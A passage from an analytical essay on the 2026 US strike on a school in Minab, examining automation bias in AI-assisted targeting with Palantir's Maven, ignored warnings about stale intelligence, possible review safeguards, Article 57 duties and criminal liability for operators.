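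That conclusion goes slightly beyond the officials' account. They said "some" personnel held this expectation but did not specify whether those people handled the Minab record. The published account also does not describe anyone reviewing that record and approving it because it had no flag.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that the likely cause was human error, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He also said that people should wait for the final investigation.

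Palantir has an obvious interest in giving this answer, but even if it is entirely true, staff could still have made an omission error. If Maven was not designed to look for stale records, the absence of a flag meant only that Maven had not checked for them. Staff who took the missing flag as clearance would have been wrong even though the software worked as intended. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

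After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such checks might have missed the analyst's note, which was in an unconnected system, but they could have found the school in public sources. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account of the investigation, notes that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

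### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's account is more critical of the commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan (2026), who summarises CNN's earlier report. Analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

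Disregarding a correct warning is neither an omission error nor a commission error. It is closer to what the Vincennes crew did when their system correctly identified an airliner. But these commanders also acted on the label, so the same approval can count as both disregarding the warning and following the label.

A commander who knows that a record is old and approves the strike anyway has accepted a risk, much as commanders do when they set a low confidence threshold for identifying targets. The commander was not misled by the machine's output, so training about automation bias would not change that decision.

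CNN's account is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the platform warned that records were stale, it is odd that staff were relying on software to tell them so. Straight Arrow News places the old intelligence in MIDB and MARS, so the warnings may have appeared there and not in Maven. Commanders and Maven's users may also have been looking at different screens. Published reports don't resolve the discrepancy, but they give reason to doubt that another alert in Maven would have saved the school, since commanders reportedly set aside the alerts they had.

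A general warning about a record's age is easy to dismiss because most old records are still right. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry the warning and four of those have since become civilian buildings. A commander who ignores every warning will be right 99% of the time. But ten analysts could compare all 400 records with recent images in less than seven hours, at ten minutes per record, and might prevent four strikes like this one. The buildings don't move, so analysts could do most of this work before a war starts.

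Legal responsibility may depend on what the warnings were about. Just Security called it unlikely that commanders would be held criminally responsible for a war crime "absent evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification". The warnings CNN describes were about the age of the data, so they might not meet that standard. Just Security called dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge because it does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

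### An old kind of mistake

In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime rather than from new technology. In a close precedent from 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

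This explanation is convincing about where the wrong label came from, but less so about why nobody caught it. The officials gave it less than two weeks after the strike, when the inquiry was still preliminary. Bloomberg's sources spoke in September, after working directly on the investigation, and named overreliance on AI as one cause among several. They were better placed to know, although anonymous officials may have reasons to blame software instead of commanders, or to protect an AI programme.

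Commission and omission are both errors by people, so "human error" is not a third category. The disagreement is about whether the software made this error more likely. Bloomberg reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing and assessing target lists from hours to minutes. Without it, Centcom might have hit fewer than the thousand or so targets it struck in the first 24 hours, and the school might not have been struck until a later day. But an officer working from a printed list would have had the same label and no more reason to doubt it.

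Faster software could also have left more time for checking. Sankar claims tasks that once took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours. Even if he overestimates the time saved, looking at a new image of each fixed target would have used only a small part of it.

### What a reviewer could have seen

Nobody has published the evidence package for the school. Targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is puzzling because imagery that old would date from about early 2019, when the fence had stood for at least two years. Bloomberg describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

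The image in the file may have been older than reported, too coarse, or cropped to the roof. In any of those cases, a reviewer could have noticed its date and asked for a newer one. Or the image may have shown the school's yard and nobody recognised it, in which case a reviewer could have caught the error by looking longer. It is therefore uncertain whether the file contained the missing fact, but the analyst's note shows that at least a hint of it existed elsewhere in the organisation.

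The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An officer could have followed that rule without knowing about the 2019 note or suspecting that there was a school.

Later safeguards depended on the same label. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's data would not have revealed the error, and that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected little harm to civilians. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, and the remaining staff did not review the site.

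Knowing that the Minab building was a school would have told a reviewer both that it was not a military target and that civilians might be inside. According to a New York Times analysis republished by the Lemkin Institute, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the most likely explanation a "target misidentification", meaning that forces attacked without realising that many civilians might be inside. Labelling the building a military target was a false alarm, and failing to report the children was a miss. Counting the strike as only one of these errors hides the other, but counting it twice would suggest two separate failures, when a single recent image could have corrected both.

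There may have been a last chance to notice the children during the attack. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. A father told the Post that the school had called him and he was already waiting outside when he heard a missile hit, followed by two more blasts five or ten seconds later. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds. If minutes passed between missiles, someone watching the site might have seen people gathering, and failing to act would be a further error, but a gap of ten seconds would have left no time to act.

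### The unpublished report

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. That stage is a wider review of imagery and intelligence that the DIA almost always carries out. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, and in May Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

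In September, without waiting for the Pentagon's report, UN investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

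The report could settle much of the dispute if it included the system logs. These might show whether the Minab record carried a warning, who dismissed it, what Maven displayed beside the target and which images staff opened. Investigators also interviewed service members involved in the strike, but their memories may be less reliable than the logs. In late November, Mehr News Agency was still reporting that the Pentagon said its investigation was under way, and no public release had followed.

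## What kind of review could catch omissions, and do the rules require it?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To catch omissions, someone has to look where the software displayed nothing. Adding another approval does little to prevent them. In Skitka's crew experiment, neither a second person nor a "Verify" prompt measurably reduced omissions.

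In the earlier example of 80 valid targets, the detector flagged nobody at 68, and the reviewer missed groups of civilians near six of these. One group was visible in the evidence package, someone elsewhere in the organisation knew about two more, and no sensor had recorded the other three. The table lists seven changes to the review, with a rough guess at how long each would take.

| Change to the review | Missing facts it can reach | Extra time for the 68 unflagged sites |
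|---|---|---|
| Reviewer looks for people before seeing any labels | Visible in the evidence package | 1 minute per site, about 1 hour |
| Separate team searches only for civilians | Visible in the package or held elsewhere | 10 minutes per site, about 11 hours |
| Second kind of sensor | Not yet recorded by any sensor | 30 minutes per site, 34 hours of sensor time |
| Display shows unsearched areas and the age of records | None directly, but it shows where to look | Seconds per site |
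| Automatic check against public maps | Held elsewhere | 10 minutes per mismatch |
| Random audit of unflagged sites | Any kind, but only at the sites sampled | 1 hour per sampled site |
| Planted test cases | None, but they measure how often reviewers overlook visible people | 3 to 4 minutes per test case |

### Looking before the label appears

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from what they believed was an AI system. In the third case, the system's verdict contradicted the statements. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the system's verdict. The others saw the verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement.

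On the third case, 66% of those who judged first agreed with the statements, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong verdict. This advantage mostly disappeared once those who had judged first saw the AI's verdict and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, which was not significantly more than the 34% in the other group.

Few people adopted the wrong verdict outright. At the confirm-or-change step, 25 of the 150 agreed with it and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI's mistake mostly made people unsure. A reviewer who has to approve or reject a strike has no middle option, and it is hard to predict which an unsure reviewer would choose.

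A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. People who judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict were nine or ten points closer to the evidence, on a 100-point scale, than those who did not. Once they had seen the verdict, only about 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases the AI got wrong.

An army that tried this would therefore have to record the first judgement and treat any disagreement with the label as a reason to stop. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process: the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a third party settles the differences. This could create a lot of work. In the first experiment, only 35% of those who judged first were right on both of the cases the AI got right, which suggests they were right on each about 59% of the time. At those rates, if a list had 90 correct and 50 wrong nominations, the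 third party would have to settle about 37 of the correct ones and 33 of the wrong ones, or half the list. Trained analysts with clearer evidence would probably disagree with correct labels less often.

Every case came with an AI verdict, so these experiments tested commission errors. For omissions, the closest evidence is Kunar's finding that people who searched a mammogram before seeing the program's marks missed fewer cancers. In targeting, the reviewer would see the unmarked image first and write down where people might be. The reviewer could then find the one group visible in the package, but not the other five.

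### A team that looks only for civilians

Chen and Terrence's tank gunners overlooked many civilians while looking for enemies, and Yeh's participants tended to overlook a high-priority device while looking for tanks. Both results suggest giving the search for civilians to a separate person instead of adding it to the analyst's instructions, though neither experiment tested this.

According to ProPublica, the US military had planned something close to this, with specialists in preventing civilian harm embedded in targeting teams. The Army also restarted a school for red teams, groups that challenge a plan from outside, and held the first course in autumn 2023. A red team that asks whether a building is really a weapons store may catch an error of commission. A civilian-harm specialist is also needed to ask who lives next door, because the target assessment may have omitted those people.

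The team's access to information matters more than its size. If it saw only the reviewer's evidence package, it would just add another approval. A team that could call other staff might have learned before the al-Jinah strike that the complex was religious. In the example, such a team could find both groups that someone elsewhere knew about.

### A second sensor, and a display that says where to point it

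To find the three unrecorded groups, an army needs a source that fails for different reasons from the first, such as a person on the ground or several hours of watching who goes in and out. In the earlier example with families indoors at 200 of 1,000 sites, an unflagged site still had a 20% chance of holding civilians. If watching the doors reveals 60% of these families and raises no false alarms, the chance falls to 9% at sites where the watchers see no civilians. In the 80-target example, watching at the same 60% rate would probably find about two of the three hidden groups.

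No commander would agree to watch all 68 sites, because an aircraft watching one house for half an hour isn't looking for the next launcher. A better display could shorten the list by replacing the blank field with a note such as "courtyard searched at 14:00, basement not visible, occupancy record from 2016". Suppose these notes show that 15 of the sites, including the three with hidden families, have rooms no sensor could see into. Watching those 15 would take seven and a half hours.

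Staff can ignore a note as easily as a prompt. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. The display would probably work better if a rule blocked approval of anything marked "not searched" until someone searched or signed a statement explaining why a search was impossible. Some officers would sign without thinking, but investigators would at least know who had decided to go ahead without a search.

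### Checking against a public map

Automatically comparing targets with public maps might have saved the children in Minab. The computing costs almost nothing. If 5% of 1,000 fixed targets showed a mismatch, one analyst could check all 50 in a little over eight hours.

Maps record what a building is for, so they would not reveal a family sheltering in a warehouse. They can also be out of date, and an enemy could register an arms depot as a clinic. A mismatch should therefore prompt a fresh look at the site, not automatically remove it from the target list. "No mismatch found" could also become another reassuring message that staff wrongly take to mean someone has checked the site for people.

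### Audits and planted cases

Even with these measures, an army would not know how many civilians it still overlooks. To estimate that, it could pick unflagged sites at random and investigate them thoroughly. Such an audit would protect few people directly, since checking seven of the 66 sites that still look empty would find, on average, fewer than one of the six unseen groups. But if auditors searched 100 random unflagged sites and found no civilians, the army could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of unflagged sites had civilians. At an hour per site, the search would take 100 hours.

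The auditors need better sources than the reviewers had. If they used the same aerial images, they would also miss people in the basements, and the army would be wrongly confident in the low omission rate it reported.

An army could test its reviewers by planting images in which civilians are visible but the software has marked nobody, then counting how often reviewers notice the civilians. Skitka measured omissions in much this way. If reviewers missed the people in 15 of 50 planted images, their true miss rate would probably be between about 19% and 44%. Giving the same images to analysts working without the software would show how much of that rate comes from relying on it.

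Planted cases might also keep reviewers searching, because civilians would appear more often. But reviewers could learn to recognise the fakes. A fake site could also reach a real strike list, so the system would have to remove every test case automatically after the review. Because the people in the planted images must be visible, good scores would not show that reviewers can find people who are hidden.

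### What happened to the US staff

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. One objective dealt with misidentified targets and cognitive bias, and another with knowledge of the civilians around a target. Together they covered much of both kinds of error, commission and omission.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its review of the plan in May 2026. The department had mostly completed seven of the objectives by February 2025 (six, according to the report's appendix), but had fully implemented none by the deadline. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that supported commands on civilian harm. As of April 2026, the Secretary of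 Defense had not announced a decision, but commands had reassigned staff and the Army had stopped paying for a civilian-harm database and red-team instructors.

The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one. In May 2026 its commander, Admiral Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions. One investigation is too few to estimate how often strike staff overlooked civilians.

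The cuts explain only part of what the plan failed to deliver. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Testers found the database unusable before the Army dropped it. The work on the civilians around a target had produced new policies but no intelligence products that commands could use. The Joint Staff had not set a common standard for how certain the intelligence must be before someone can declare a positive identification. Even with full funding, the programme might therefore have failed to put a civilian-harm analyst beside each targeting team by the time of the Iran war.

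The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, argued that the department didn't need a plan to ensure it was complying with federal law. He said it already complied because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General replied that the law also requires that official to develop and oversee a working policy. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the Inspector General's review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes doubts about the Inspector General's political independence but finds that many of the office's conclusions match earlier outside research.

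The remaining staff developed an AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes, short enough to be done before many more strikes. But the figure measures only speed. Without a count of the occupied buildings the assistant missed, a commander can't know how far to trust an assessment that finds no civilians.

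### What Article 57 asks for

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives. They must also take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or minimise incidental harm to civilians, and must not launch attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon's own law of war rules also require its forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect them.

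The duty to verify mainly guards against commission errors. An officer who approves a strike on the bakery because of its label, without opening the photograph of the bread queue, has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to take precautions concerns the family next door, whom the staff may overlook because no system reported them.

The two errors do not correspond exactly to the duties in Article 57, because the errors depend on what the machine displayed and the duties are divided by who is at risk. An officer who trusts a wrong "0" in the civilian box makes a commission error, but the failure concerns precautions. Staff who overlook a hospital sign because the software didn't flag it make an omission error and fail to verify the target.

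The article is more explicit about checking the target than about searching for civilians. Its sentence on precautions mentions choosing the weapon and method but not gathering information. The most sensible reading is that it implies a search, because nobody can choose a weapon that spares a family without finding out whether a family is there. But an army could review every label carefully, never search for civilians, and still argue that it had followed the text.

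States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A ten-minute search may not be feasible if a launcher is about to fire, but it almost always is for a building that has been on a target list for ten years. The standard is harder to apply after staff cuts. A commander with no civilian-harm analysts can truthfully say that a search was impracticable, but if that always excused the state, a government could weaken its duty by dismissing the people who carry it out.

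### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths. A launcher that fires while analysts study the neighbouring house may kill soldiers, or civilians in the town it is aimed at. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes the argument that adversaries are automating their targeting and an army that doesn't keep up risks defeat. The essay calls this argument incomplete but not necessarily wrong. It also accepts that existing reviews can't be sustained at the new pace, since 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision.

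Those 86 seconds are the time available per decision if one person makes them all in turn. Twenty officers working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes per decision. Staff can also check fixed targets months before a war. Time pressure is therefore greatest for targets that move or have just appeared, and a rule on searches could allow exceptions for them.

The Daily Herald reports that some military leaders found the older layers of approval slow and bureaucratic, and that Hegseth has since let commanders authorise strikes without higher approval. It also reports that commanders welcomed the civilian-harm specialists. These reactions are consistent, because an extra approval delays a strike without adding information, while a specialist who knows the area may tell the commander something new.

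The essay proposes using AI to speed up oversight too, as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. If it could search maps, archives and other units' notes, it might find the two groups known elsewhere in the organisation within seconds, but it would not find the three hidden groups. If it read only the evidence package, it might repeat the targeting software's mistakes.

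### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support systems

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo that Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote after the Iran war began. They attribute the gap to a flawed presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still decides. The law of war still applies to strikes planned with this software, so the gap is in the Pentagon's own safeguards.

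Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, and to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. They would also require logs and legal reviews of the software. Better logs would help investigators establish what staff saw. But reviewers would still only be approving or rejecting targets the AI had generated, so the proposed rule would not require anyone to look for a family that no system had reported.

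Their proposal to test these systems in realistic simulated battles would do more to catch omissions. The testers would know where they had placed the civilians and could count how many the software and its users missed. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive, it could require that count before any system entered service. It could also require a search of the surroundings before each strike when time allowed.

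### When is an operator criminally responsible?

A state can violate Article 57 without anyone committing a crime, because criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a drone that asks its operator for permission to fire on a "military vehicle" that is really a civilian car. In another version, the target is lawful but the machine has failed to detect civilians nearby. Coco's subject is autonomous weapons, but the reasoning should also apply to an officer who approves targets nominated by software.

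Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who honestly believed the label did not know that the car was civilian, and Coco concludes that the mistake would probably prevent a conviction. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, though a very unreasonable one may be evidence that the operator is lying.

The crime of causing excessive incidental harm is even harder to prove after an omission. The court's rules require the accused to have personally judged the expected civilian harm excessive, and an operator who never learned of the family next door cannot have made that judgement. The charge therefore gives no one a legal reason to search for neighbours, because operators who find out less about them are safer from it.

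Some courts have accepted a lower standard, recklessness, which covers people who foresee a possible error and accept the risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied it to attacks on civilians. It could cover an operator who doubted the machine and went ahead, but not one who trusted it completely. The design of the display could therefore matter in court. An officer who approved a strike after seeing the words "basement not searched" would find it harder to deny knowing of the risk than one who saw a blank field.

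A negligence standard goes further, because it covers a failure to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed. National laws could use it, and Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or even strict liability for crimes committed with automated weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Prosecuting commanders instead is difficult, because on the usual view a commander is responsible only for crimes that subordinates committed, and an operator who made an honest mistake has committed none.

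Harsher liability might make operators more careful, but Coco acknowledges that the evidence is disputed. In the cockpit study, formal accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots. Harsher liability could also make officers prefer not to know what a search would reveal. Coco mentions the milder option of making operators explain in full why they accepted the machine's target. To cover omissions, they would also need to state who looked for civilians around the target, when, and with what.
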